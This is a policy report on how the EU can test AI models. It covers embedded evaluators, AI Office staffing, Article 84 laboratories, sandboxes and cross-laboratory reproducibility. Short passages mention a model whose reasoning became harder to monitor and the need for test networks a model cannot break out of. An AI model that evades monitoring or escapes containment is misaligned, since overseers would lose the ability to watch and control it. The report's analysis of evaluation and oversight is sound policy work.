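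Even a good evaluator learns little from a few days of using a model through an ordinary interface. The AI Office is therefore also studying "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work in a company for an extended period with employee-like access to its models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. The open questions include whether evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, who settles disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report. The Office also asks whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period, since evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to share the staff's views.

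Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, though no law required them to. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it was working with four organisations: METR, the safety laboratory Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire.

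| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Commission under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Four organisations | Officials or appointed experts |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each | Set by the Commission, including employee-level access |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently | Experts must protect confidential information |
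| Company's influence | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can raise concerns about an expert's independence |
| If the company refuses | No penalty under the Act | No penalty under the Act | Possible fine |

Anthropic's terms give METR the stronger right to publish, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and may publish less. OpenAI admits more organisations, so one team is more likely to catch what another misses, but each sees only what falls within its agreed scope. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning that arrives after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it.

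The bank comparison is limited because a developer can decline or end a voluntary arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded third-party evaluators.

Embedded evaluators could partly make up for the gap before release, since they may see models the AI Office has no clear right to inspect. But they report under terms agreed with the company, so the Office could not assume that a report without warnings means there was nothing to warn about. It could still use what they publish to decide what to request under Article 91.

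### Who decides what is safe

More access would not settle what evaluators should conclude. Martino Lena argues that providers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The Code requires them to justify some of these choices, such as their criteria for acceptable risk, but leaves them considerable freedom to decide what counts as an adequate justification.

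One of her examples also concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring has become, but not how much of a loss the public should accept, which OpenAI decided for everyone who might be affected.

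In an open letter to EU leaders, the think tank The Future Society and other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. As Uuk reports, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about computing power used and evaluation results. Verification would catch false or careless claims, but it would do less about a truthful report that applies a lenient threshold.

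Martino Lena opposes fixed regulatory thresholds because the technology changes too quickly. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of decision points in a model's development. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, and the Office could compare their answers.

This would be a modest reform, and providers could still choose badly. But in the biological trial described above, the AI Office would learn that one company had asked whether the model's help was proven, while another had asked whether dangerous help was ruled out. It could then require the first company to explain its choice before accepting its claim of "no significant uplift".

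## Laboratories, staff, computing and money

The AI Office can order a developer to open a model for testing, but it needs people who can test the model and a safe place to do it. About 40 people work in its AI safety unit. The AI Act also requires the Commission to provide shared AI laboratories for the member states, but none appears to exist yet.

### What a laboratory needs

The requirements depend on what the laboratory tests. A small team with an ordinary server could test the CV tool, but checking a developer's biological-risk tests would require much more.

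| | CV tool | Biological-risk test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two or three for a few weeks | A permanent team |
| Domain experts | Recruiters, specialists in discrimination | Virologists, biosecurity experts |
| Access | A working copy of the tool | Also a version of the model that does not refuse requests |
| Test data | Secret CVs in several languages | Secret expert questions, trials with people |
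| Computing | An ordinary server | Secure machines, a large budget for model use |
| Security clearance | None | Needed for some staff |

Evaluators design the tests, run them and interpret the results. They can rarely judge whether a model's advice on laboratory work is correct, so they need virologists for biological risks and professional hackers for cyber risks. A testing laboratory has work for its evaluators all year but may need a particular virologist for only a few weeks. Countries could therefore share these experts more easily than they could share evaluators.

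Secret test questions take a lot of expert time to produce. If one expert spends half a day writing a question and another spends half a day checking it, a set of 200 takes 200 working days, or 40 person-weeks. Once the questions leak, the laboratory has to write a new set. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, because a list of the hardest steps in making a weapon would help someone trying to make one. People who handle such material need security clearance from a member state, even if they are EU officials. A team from six countries may therefore have to wait for six national authorities to clear its members.

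Testers usually need little computing of their own, because they send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The experts quoted in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) found that European computing infrastructure is not yet at the scale that frontier AI requires, but they were mainly discussing how Europe could build such models. The name-swapping test on 2,000 CVs takes only 4,000 short requests. Tests of AI agents cost more. Running 200 hacking tasks ten times each would cost €100,000, at an assumed €50 per run. For heavier work, the AI Act's recitals, reproduced on a page titled *Recital (44)*, point to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme.

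Security is harder. A laboratory that receives a copy of a model's weights has to protect them as well as the developer does, or thieves will target the laboratory instead. To test the model's hacking skills, the laboratory also needs a closed network that the model cannot leave. OpenAI failed to build one in July 2026, although it has far more money and staff than any public AI laboratory in the EU.

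Software is probably the cheapest item because laboratories can share it. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has published a collection of ready-made tests for language models, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which compares the institute with the AI Office.

### The laboratory that Article 84 requires

The Commission must designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure" under the European Commission's *Article 84*. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 152*, is to support enforcement and strengthen the capacities of the member states. Article 84 takes most of the laboratory's tasks from an older law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Article 21(6) of that law, available on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, lists three tasks:

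- testing products at the request of market surveillance authorities, the Commission or the Union Product Compliance Network, a forum of national product authorities and the Commission;
- giving the Network independent technical or scientific advice;
- developing new techniques and methods of analysis.

Under Article 84, the laboratory also advises the AI Board, the Commission and individual authorities. If Lithuanian applicants complained about the CV tool, their regulator could ask the laboratory to run the name-swapping test, or to advise on how many CVs the regulator would need to run it itself. New methods may be the laboratory's most useful product, because many European standards for AI are unfinished. If the laboratory developed a test for one country's authority, authorities in the other 26 could use it too.

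As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have designated any such laboratory, and Article 84 sets no deadline. For other products, the Commission follows *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1267* (2022). It consults the Network on which products need a laboratory and what conditions to set, then invites public laboratories in the member states to apply. It can also appoint its own laboratories directly. It reviews each designation regularly and can withdraw it if the laboratory no longer meets the conditions.

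The European Commission opened its first call for expressions of interest on 26 July 2022, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for expression of interest* (2022). On 24 April 2023, a laboratory in Kaunas, Lithuania, became the EU's testing facility for radio equipment. Lithuania's Communications Regulatory Authority, which runs the laboratory, explains in *CRA laboratory designated as EU testing institution* (2023) that the laboratory tests products such as bank card readers and electric cars. It also tests samples from other countries' markets and trains those countries' experts.

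The Commission has since designated laboratories for several other product groups. In July 2026 it chose a Greek state laboratory for textiles, with a review every five years, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1481* (2026). The Commission's more recent call, *Personal protective equipment (PPE) and Pyrotechnic Articles and Explosives for Civil Uses*, closed on 16 October 2026.

If designation took as long as it did for the Kaunas laboratory, a call for AI laboratories in January 2027 would produce one by October, two months before the rules for recruitment tools apply. That may be optimistic, because the Kaunas laboratory had accreditation for more than 150 standards, while an AI laboratory would have few finished standards to prove its competence against. The Commission could save time by appointing its own research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), without a call. The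 JRC already has a centre that studies the algorithms of large online platforms to help enforce the Digital Services Act.

Article 84 refers only to the list of tasks in Article 21, not to the rest of that article. The remaining rules require testing facilities to be accredited and to serve only public bodies. They also entitle the facilities to payment and allow them to receive EU funding. The Commission could apply these rules to AI because the market surveillance law covers AI systems, but it should decide whether they apply before it opens a call. A laboratory that works only for public bodies has no commercial reason to please developers, but it also receives no income from them. If the Lithuanian regulator had to pay the full price of every test, it would probably order few of them, so the laboratory would need EU money.

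### The AI Office's own staff

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave the European Parliament these figures before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026) gave a lower figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The New York Times reported about 40 in September, according to Uuk. These small differences may come from vacancies or ways of counting.

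These people cannot spend all their time on tests, because the Office also has to read safety reports, follow up incidents and question developers. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units combined. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures cover more than the safety unit, so comparing them with 40 overstates the gap, but it is still large.

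Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen later reported just over 140, so the Office either hired fewer people than planned or lost staff while it was hiring. At least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

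Job advertisements at the time offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. The Commission can do little about that difference, but it creates other obstacles itself. Hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Office can employ only EU citizens, in a field with few European specialists, and Transformer also describes political pressure to balance nationalities, which narrows the choice further.

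The Office can also pay contractors to do some of the work. In July 2025 it opened a €9 million tender, financed by the Digital Europe Programme, for help with monitoring the systemic risks of general-purpose models (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). Assuming a specialist costs €150,000 a year with overheads, and none of the money goes on software or model use, €9 million would pay for 60 person-years, such as 20 people for three years. Those 20 people would enlarge the safety unit by half, but contractors take much of their experience with them when the contract ends.

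The scientific panel has 60 members who serve for two years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. It can help with difficult questions and could, for example, supply a virologist to check a test design, but it cannot replace a permanent team that tests every new model.

The July 2026 amendments introduced a duty to give the AI Office adequate resources. The Office can cite this duty in budget negotiations, but "adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate" in the rule on accuracy. Compliance would have been easier to check if the amendments had set a minimum number of evaluators.

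### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) contains plans for another testing body. The Commission will open a call for an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models", which must cover cybersecurity and may cover other risks, such as biotechnology. It expects the body to start work in 2027. The Commission wants the new body mainly because most leading organisations that test models for developers before release are based outside the EU.

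Developers could use the new body as an external evaluator under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office would receive its findings. It would not be a conformity assessment body, so a good result would not certify the model.

It would thus work for developers and support the authority that supervises them. If developers pay, it will have the same reason as notified bodies to be lenient. If the EU pays, taxpayers will cover part of the compliance costs of some very rich companies. The Commission's description of the project does not settle who will pay, and includes no budget or staff numbers.

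It also does not connect the project with Article 84. One organisation could in principle do both jobs with the same evaluators, machines and test questions. But if the Commission applied the older law's rule that testing facilities may serve only public bodies, the Article 84 laboratory could not accept work from developers. The EU would then need two organisations, which would compete for the same few specialists.

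Under the action plan, the JRC and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are also to develop a secure testing platform, due in the last quarter of 2026. Operators of critical infrastructure and public authorities will use it to test how well AI performs defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing security holes. They will arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs.

The European Commission does not intend to use this platform to check models against the AI Act, because it considers that different work that needs different skills. The two kinds of work overlap more in equipment than in skills. The platform will include "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which people can practise attacks without harming real systems. Evaluators need such networks to measure a model's hacking ability, and could probably reuse these if they first made sure that a model could not break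 out.

### National institutes and the British comparison

France set up INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and its security, in early 2025 by linking four existing organisations instead of building a new laboratory. They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of data scientists. This was quick and gave INESIA experienced people from the start, though they also have other work at their own organisations. The arrangement also makes INESIA's size hard to compare with that of an institute that employs its own staff.

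Other countries have relevant expertise but organise it differently. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is mainly a supervisor, as is the department of the Dutch data protection authority that coordinates algorithm oversight. In Germany, the federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, has worked on security criteria for AI. A supervisor that can investigate a company may still have to send its product elsewhere for a difficult test, so the number of national AI authorities is a poor guide to how many tests Europe could run.

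The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger than the AI Office's safety unit. The table uses 2025 figures for the institute and for both budgets, because the two organisations' finances were last compared that year.

| | AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | More than 140 in 2026 | About 250 in August 2025 |
| Technical specialists | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit, some in other units | About 90 |
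| Budget | €46.5 million | £100 million at its launch |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical posts |
| Access to models | Can demand it and fine those who refuse | Depends on agreement with the developer |

The institute began with nearly two and a half times the AI Office's budget, at the exchange rates Transformer used. It can pay more than normal civil service salaries, and its founders kept it out of much of the government's bureaucracy. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, the institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, when the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation.

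The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which has to enforce a law and also promotes the use of AI, while the British institute can concentrate on research and testing. The institute has no legal power to insist on access, as it found with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The AI Office has that power but fewer people to use it.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the EU and Britain could test models together after release, share software, and agree on who evaluates which systems. They recommended working separately when a test depends on confidential information or privileged access to a model. This would exclude many of the most informative tests from joint work, so the EU could borrow British methods but would still need its own team.

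### How many people the tests would take

Suppose developers release 12 major models a year, and a laboratory tests each model for six kinds of risk, spending ten person-weeks on each risk. That makes 12 × 6 × 10 = 720 person-weeks a year. If each specialist works 44 weeks a year, the laboratory needs 720 / 44, or about 16 specialists working full-time on these tests. All these inputs are assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

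| Assumption | Starting value | Lower workload | Higher workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-weeks per risk | 10 | 3: about 5 people | 30: about 49 people |
| Major releases a year | 12 | 6: about 8 people | 24: about 33 people |
| Kinds of risk | 6 | 4: about 11 people | 8: about 22 people |
| Working weeks a year | 44 | 46: about 16 people | 40: about 18 people |

The effort per risk affects the result most because it is the most uncertain. A laboratory might run a set of existing questions and analyse the answers in three person-weeks, while a trial with 120 students could easily take 30. The starting value also assumes that the tests already exist. If the laboratory had to write 200 new questions for each of the six risks every year, at 40 person-weeks per set, it would need another 240 person-weeks, or between five and six more people.

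Sixteen people would be about two-fifths of the AI Office's safety unit. A laboratory would need more at busy times, because developers do not release models at regular intervals. Testing one release takes 60 person-weeks, so a laboratory that wants to finish within four weeks needs 15 people for that model. If three developers release models in the same month, it needs 45, more than the whole safety unit. Borrowing staff from other laboratories would be difficult at such times, because those laboratories would want to test the same models.

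If five national institutes each repeated the entire programme, together they would need about 82 people, 65 more than a single laboratory. Europe would get independent confirmation of the results, but its value would depend on whether the institutes make different mistakes.

Suppose one laboratory overlooks a dangerous ability in 20% of the models that have it. If laboratories err independently, two would both overlook it in 4% of cases, and five in 0.03%. But laboratories that use the same questions and software will often overlook the same things. If half of the 20% comes from weaknesses that all the laboratories share, two would both overlook the ability in about 11% of cases, and five in about 10%. The second laboratory would then provide nearly all the benefit of adding laboratories, and the other three would add almost nothing unless they used different methods.

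More laboratories also produce more false alarms. If each laboratory wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and a single flag triggers an investigation, five independent laboratories would trigger investigations of about 23% of harmless models.

Two laboratories per risk would therefore use scarce specialists better than five. They would need about 33 people in total, and institutes could divide the risks according to their strengths. For example, one with experienced hackers could take cyber risks, and one with access to virologists could take biological risks. Small countries could host laboratories too, as Lithuania does for radio equipment in Kaunas.

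In a still cheaper arrangement, one laboratory would run every test and a second would repeat a fifth of them. This arrangement would take about 20 people. The second laboratory should choose its sample at random, and only after the first has submitted its results, so that the first has to take equal care with every test.

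## Sandboxes and trials in real conditions

Laboratory tests of the CV tool leave out the recruiters who will use it. Some recruiters may accept the tool's top five without reading any other CV, and others may overrule it more often when it puts a woman first. The name-swapping test would miss both habits, because it measures the tool's scores rather than the decisions people make with them. Some applicants will also copy whole phrases from the job description once they learn that software reads their CVs.

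Rare faults are also easier to find in use. Suppose the tool gives a score of zero to one CV in 10,000 because it misreads an unusual layout. A laboratory that tests 2,000 CVs has about an 18% chance of seeing this at least once. A trial with 30,000 real applicants has a 95% chance, but an applicant whose CV is misread may miss out on a job.

The AI Act sets rules for trials in real conditions, but leaves most other testing before sale unregulated. A company cannot avoid these rules by calling its product a "beta". *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that even supplying a system free of charge can count as putting it on the market.

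### Three legal routes

| | Regulatory sandbox (Article 57) | Trial outside a sandbox (Article 60) | National framework (Article 60a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Any innovative AI system | High-risk systems, except those in the next column | AI in cars, trains, aircraft and similar products |
| Who agrees the plan | The provider and the authority | The provider writes it, the market surveillance authority approves it | The provider and the authority for that product |
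| What protects people | Supervision, and safeguards agreed for each project | Consent, time limits, reversible decisions | Most of the Article 60 safeguards |
| What the provider gets | An exit report, and written proof on request | Its own test data | Its own test data, plus anything the framework adds |

In a sandbox, a company voluntarily develops and tests its system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before sale. The plan sets out the objectives, the safeguards and the help the authority will give. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority supervises that part. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for certain projects in the public interest. These include projects in health care and transport, but not recruitment.

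A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act. It remains liable for any damage it causes, and the authority can suspend the tests if they create serious risks.

Under Article 60, a company can run a trial without joining a sandbox. The July 2026 amendments extended this route from Annex III uses to products such as medical devices. The company needs approval from the market surveillance authority in the country where the trial takes place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires an explicit decision. If the authority is understaffed, a trial could therefore start before any official has examined it.

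Article 60 protects the people in the trial in several ways:

- They must give informed consent, except in some police trials, and can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted.
- The trial may last six months, with one extension of up to six more.
- Qualified people must oversee it, and the authority can inspect it without warning.
- The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
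- After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the trial.

Consent is a weak protection in recruitment. An applicant who needs the job may fear that refusing will count against them, even though the law forbids this. Refusals can also distort the trial's results. If the people the tool marks down are more likely to distrust it and refuse, the trial will make the tool look fairer than it is.

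The new Article 60a allows member states to create their own frameworks for trials of AI in vehicles and other products whose safety laws apply largely in place of the AI Act. The trials must examine whether a system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the new provisions on real-world testing take effect on 2 August 2026.

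The article carries over most of the safeguards from Article 60 but omits the one on reversible decisions, presumably because an action such as a car braking cannot be undone. Consent is also a problem, because passengers can agree to ride in a driverless bus but pedestrians in front of it have no such choice. The Act defines the "subject" of a trial as somebody who participates in it, which probably excludes those pedestrians. National frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, so they will have to protect bystanders in some other way.

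### Joint sandboxes and a sandbox in Brussels

Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, four months before the rules for recruitment tools apply. A state can meet this duty through a joint sandbox with other states, which would suit small countries with few specialists.

The Commission adopted common rules for all these sandboxes on 10 November 2026, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website that tracks EU law, reproduces the recitals. They encourage joint sandboxes, which states should set up through a framework agreement and which should cover each country as well as a national sandbox would. Authorities should use the same admission criteria and the AI Board's templates, and depart from the templates only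 where strictly necessary. Small companies should normally take part for free, while larger ones may have to pay the actual costs.

A company that knows the procedure in Lisbon should therefore find a similar one in Helsinki. But the recitals deal mainly with admission, costs, cooperation and reports. They don't specify how to test a CV tool, so two sandboxes could follow the same rules and still measure different things.

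The adopted text also allows the AI Office to open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, but doesn't require it to or set a date. CMS gave 2028 as the starting year when it described the Commission's proposal. Small and medium-sized companies will have priority, but few are likely to qualify because most of these systems come from companies that built their own general-purpose model or run a very large platform.

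### Spain's first results

Spain finished the EU's first AI sandbox in June 2026. In August 2025 it was the only country with one operating, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Five other states were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any. The count is more than a year old, and some of these countries have probably made progress since, though the new deadline gives them less reason to hurry.

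The Spanish sandbox started in April 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) lists six sectors: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products. The participating companies went through simulated conformity assessments, which covered documents, human oversight and technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias.

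Spain's AI sandbox received 44 applications, and 11 systems completed the programme, according to the Spanish Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Participants received training and advice, analysed and adapted their systems, and then checked whether the systems complied with the AI Act. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, plans further calls for applications under a national AI bill that the government approved in May.

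The main published result is a set of 16 guides: two introductions, 13 guides to technical requirements and a checklist tool. They are not binding, but companies can use them while most of the harmonised standards are missing. Neither announcement gives an error rate, a measured gap between groups or the reason one system did not finish. An authority elsewhere could use the guides to plan its own sandbox, but could not learn from the announcements which faults the Spanish tests found.

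### Testing sites for companies

The EU also pays for places where companies can try out AI products. In 2023 the Commission, member states and 128 partner organisations launched four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, with a combined budget of €220 million over five years. Each is a network of sites in several countries, led by a research institution:

| Sector | Facility | Lead institution |
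|---|---|---|
| Farming and food | agrifoodTEF | Fondazione Bruno Kessler, Italy |
| Manufacturing | AI-MATTERS | CEA, France |
| Health care | TEF-Health | Charité, Germany |
| Cities | Citcom.ai | Technical University of Denmark |

A start-up can, for example, try a weeding robot in a test field or diagnostic software with a hospital. No facility covers recruitment, so the CV company would have to find its own partners.

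The facilities work for companies because the EU set them up to help European products reach the market. A facility that also tested for authorities might have to judge a product it had just helped to improve. The facilities also could not serve as the Article 84 laboratory if the Commission reserves that role for laboratories that work only for public bodies. The new sandbox rules link the facilities to authorities more loosely. Under the recitals, authorities should involve the facilities where appropriate, so a company could run its trial at one while an authority supervises.

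The five-year funding began in January 2023. Unless the EU extends it, the money will run out at the end of 2027, just as the first high-risk rules begin to apply.

### Driverless vehicles in 18 countries

States sometimes coordinate trials without being legally required to. On 8 June 2026, ministers from 18 member states signed a declaration of intent on large cross-border testbeds for autonomous vehicles, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). In one workstream, the states will develop common principles for approvals and coordinate their permit procedures. In the other, they will organise deployments, mainly in public transport, freight and logistics.

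Two-thirds of the member states signed the declaration, including Germany, France, Italy and Poland. Governments have an obvious reason to cooperate on vehicles, since hauliers have little use for a lorry that may drive itself only as far as the border. But the declaration does not oblige any country to accept another's permit, and nine countries did not sign it. One of them is Slovenia, which a driverless lorry would have to cross to get from Trieste to Zagreb. Spain did not sign either, despite its experience with the AI sandbox.

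The first EU funding is also modest. The Commission has set aside €20 million for digital infrastructure for autonomous driving, or about €1.1 million per signatory if split equally. This money would not pay for people to evaluate the trials.

Article 60a, which the legislators adopted a month later, could give the project a firmer basis because it allows states to write a framework jointly. If the 18 signatories did so, a manufacturer would face one set of safety requirements instead of 18. The signatories could start before vehicle trials are possible in AI sandboxes. According to Europalov's text of the recitals, sandbox trials of vehicles have to wait until the EU has written the AI Act's high-risk requirements into vehicle law.

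### Evidence from another country

The CV company might complete a sandbox in Portugal and then sell its tool in Finland. Article 58 requires the common rules to ensure that all member states recognise participation in a sandbox and give it the same legal effects. The recitals of the new regulation go a little further and mention "mutual recognition of the results". They also say that leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell the system or grounds for a presumption of conformity. Authorities and notified bodies should take the exit report "positively" into account and use it to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

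The Finnish authority therefore cannot ignore the Portuguese report, but it can disagree with it. The law does not settle how much contrary evidence the authority would need, or whether it must accept a measurement it considers badly designed. The CV company assesses its own product, so there is no notified body whose work the report could shorten. The company can add the report to its technical documentation and show it to the Finnish authority if asked.

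The Finns may not see an unfavourable exit report, because Article 57 lets the Commission and the AI Board read one only if the company agrees, and allows publication only if both the company and the authority agree. If the authority publishes a report, the recitals suggest using a language that many companies across Europe understand.

Trials outside sandboxes have even less legal effect abroad. A company that wants to run an Article 60 trial in five countries needs five approvals, and Article 60 has no rule on recognising the results. Companies must register most of these trials in an EU database, where market surveillance authorities in every country can see them, but the entries describe the system and the plan, not the findings. Article 60a does not include this duty to register, so a Finnish authority might not even know about a vehicle trial in Portugal.

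Even a generous recognition rule could not make every result transferable. A trial with Portuguese nurses shows how recruiters and applicants behave there, but the findings may not hold for Finnish engineers, who write different CVs in another language and whose recruiters may trust software more or less. An exit report would be more useful abroad if it described the participants and setting in enough detail for another authority to judge how far the findings apply.

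### Help for companies or scrutiny of products

Critics worry that sandboxes help companies more than they protect the public. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that providers might choose less strict sandboxes, which would make enforcement inconsistent. Mutual recognition makes this more tempting, because a report from a lenient authority has the same formal status as one from a strict one.

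*Testbed Europe* argues more broadly that the Act sets up a permanent system of experiments and so determines "who bears technological uncertainty". In a trial of the CV tool, the company gains data and protection from fines, while the applicants bear much of the risk that the tool is wrong. The authority's double role is also a problem, because officials who have advised a company for a year may find it hard to conclude that its product is still unfit for sale.

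Supporters can reply that without a sandbox there would probably be less scrutiny. The CV company would assess its own tool and test it on its first customers' applicants, with no official watching. Authorities also need to learn how these systems work before they can supervise them well. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* lists this learning as an aim, alongside innovation and legal certainty. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) also takes a favourable view of a separate Commission proposal for sandboxes in general, which he thinks could simplify rules from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation.

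Member states agreed on that recommendation on 4 December. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the recommendation calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. It is not binding, and the Commission proposed it for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, so AI sandboxes keep their own rules.

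The supporters' argument is convincing for companies that would otherwise test alone, but sandboxes reach few of them. Spain admitted 12 systems in its first round, and companies that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than average. The critics' fear of leniency is harder to assess, because outsiders would need to see what the authorities found and what they made companies change. Under the present rules, a company can keep that information from the public by refusing to let the authority publish its exit report.

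## Getting the same result in different laboratories

If a Finnish authority repeats a Portuguese test and gets a different figure, the product may have changed, one laboratory may have made a mistake, or both may have worked competently but measured slightly different things. Authorities need to know which of these happened before they argue about what to do with the product.

### Eight points apart

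The numbers in this example are invented. Laboratory A, in Portugal, sends a chatbot 300 requests for help with crimes and judges 42 of the answers (14%) unsafe. Laboratory B, in Finland, runs what it believes is the same test and judges 66 of 300 answers (22%) unsafe.

The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.14 × 0.86 / 300 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 300), or about 3.1 percentage points. Dividing the 8-point difference by this gives a z value of about 2.6. If both laboratories were measuring the same rate, a gap at least this large would occur in only about one in a hundred pairs of tests, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

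If a standard allowed at most 18% unsafe answers, the chatbot would pass in Portugal and fail in Finland. The 95% confidence interval is 10.1% to 17.9% for laboratory A and 17.3% to 26.7% for laboratory B, so B's result does not rule out a true rate just below the limit. If a product failed only when its whole interval was above the limit, the chatbot would pass in both countries, but the laboratories' results would still differ.

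The formula assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. If both laboratories used the same 300 requests, comparing the results request by request is more precise. Suppose 36 requests produced unsafe answers in both laboratories, 6 only in A and 30 only in B. The standard error of the difference is √(6 + 30) / 300, or 2 points, and z is 4. Chance is now an even less plausible explanation for the difference, and the laboratories can examine the 36 requests on which they disagreed.

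To find the cause, each laboratory can also grade the other's answers:

| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by A | 42 unsafe | 48 unsafe |
| Graded by B | 59 unsafe | 66 unsafe |

Switching from A's grading to B's adds 17 or 18 answers to the unsafe count, while switching from A's answers to B's adds only 6 or 7. The chatbot behaved much the same in both laboratories, but B grades more strictly. The laboratories should therefore examine their grading rules before the chatbot's settings.

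### Three institutes and a maths test

Government institutes have run into the same problem with real models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU (represented by the AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Network ran three joint exercises in its first year, mainly to learn how to test.

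| | November 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2025: fraud and data leaks | July 2025: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, AI Office, Australia |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models | Two unnamed open models |
| Tasks | Three public test sets | 699 requests | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks |
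| Languages | 14 in one test set | 10 | 9 | Not compared |

The first exercise included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two used the same examples. But Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

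The institutes shared their code and read the model's responses together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and that they had set different limits on the length of a response. A model that reaches the limit before writing the final number gets no credit, even if its reasoning is correct. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which cut its gap with the US from 6.5 points to 0.2.

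For SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute gave detailed instructions and let the model reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with the UK's basic instructions and no examples. All three results are correct, but the UK score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the US score to what the model can do with some help.

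The experts met every week and anyone could download the model, which made it easier to find the cause of a difference in results. But an authority that receives only a score from abroad can't check how the other laboratory extracted the answers.

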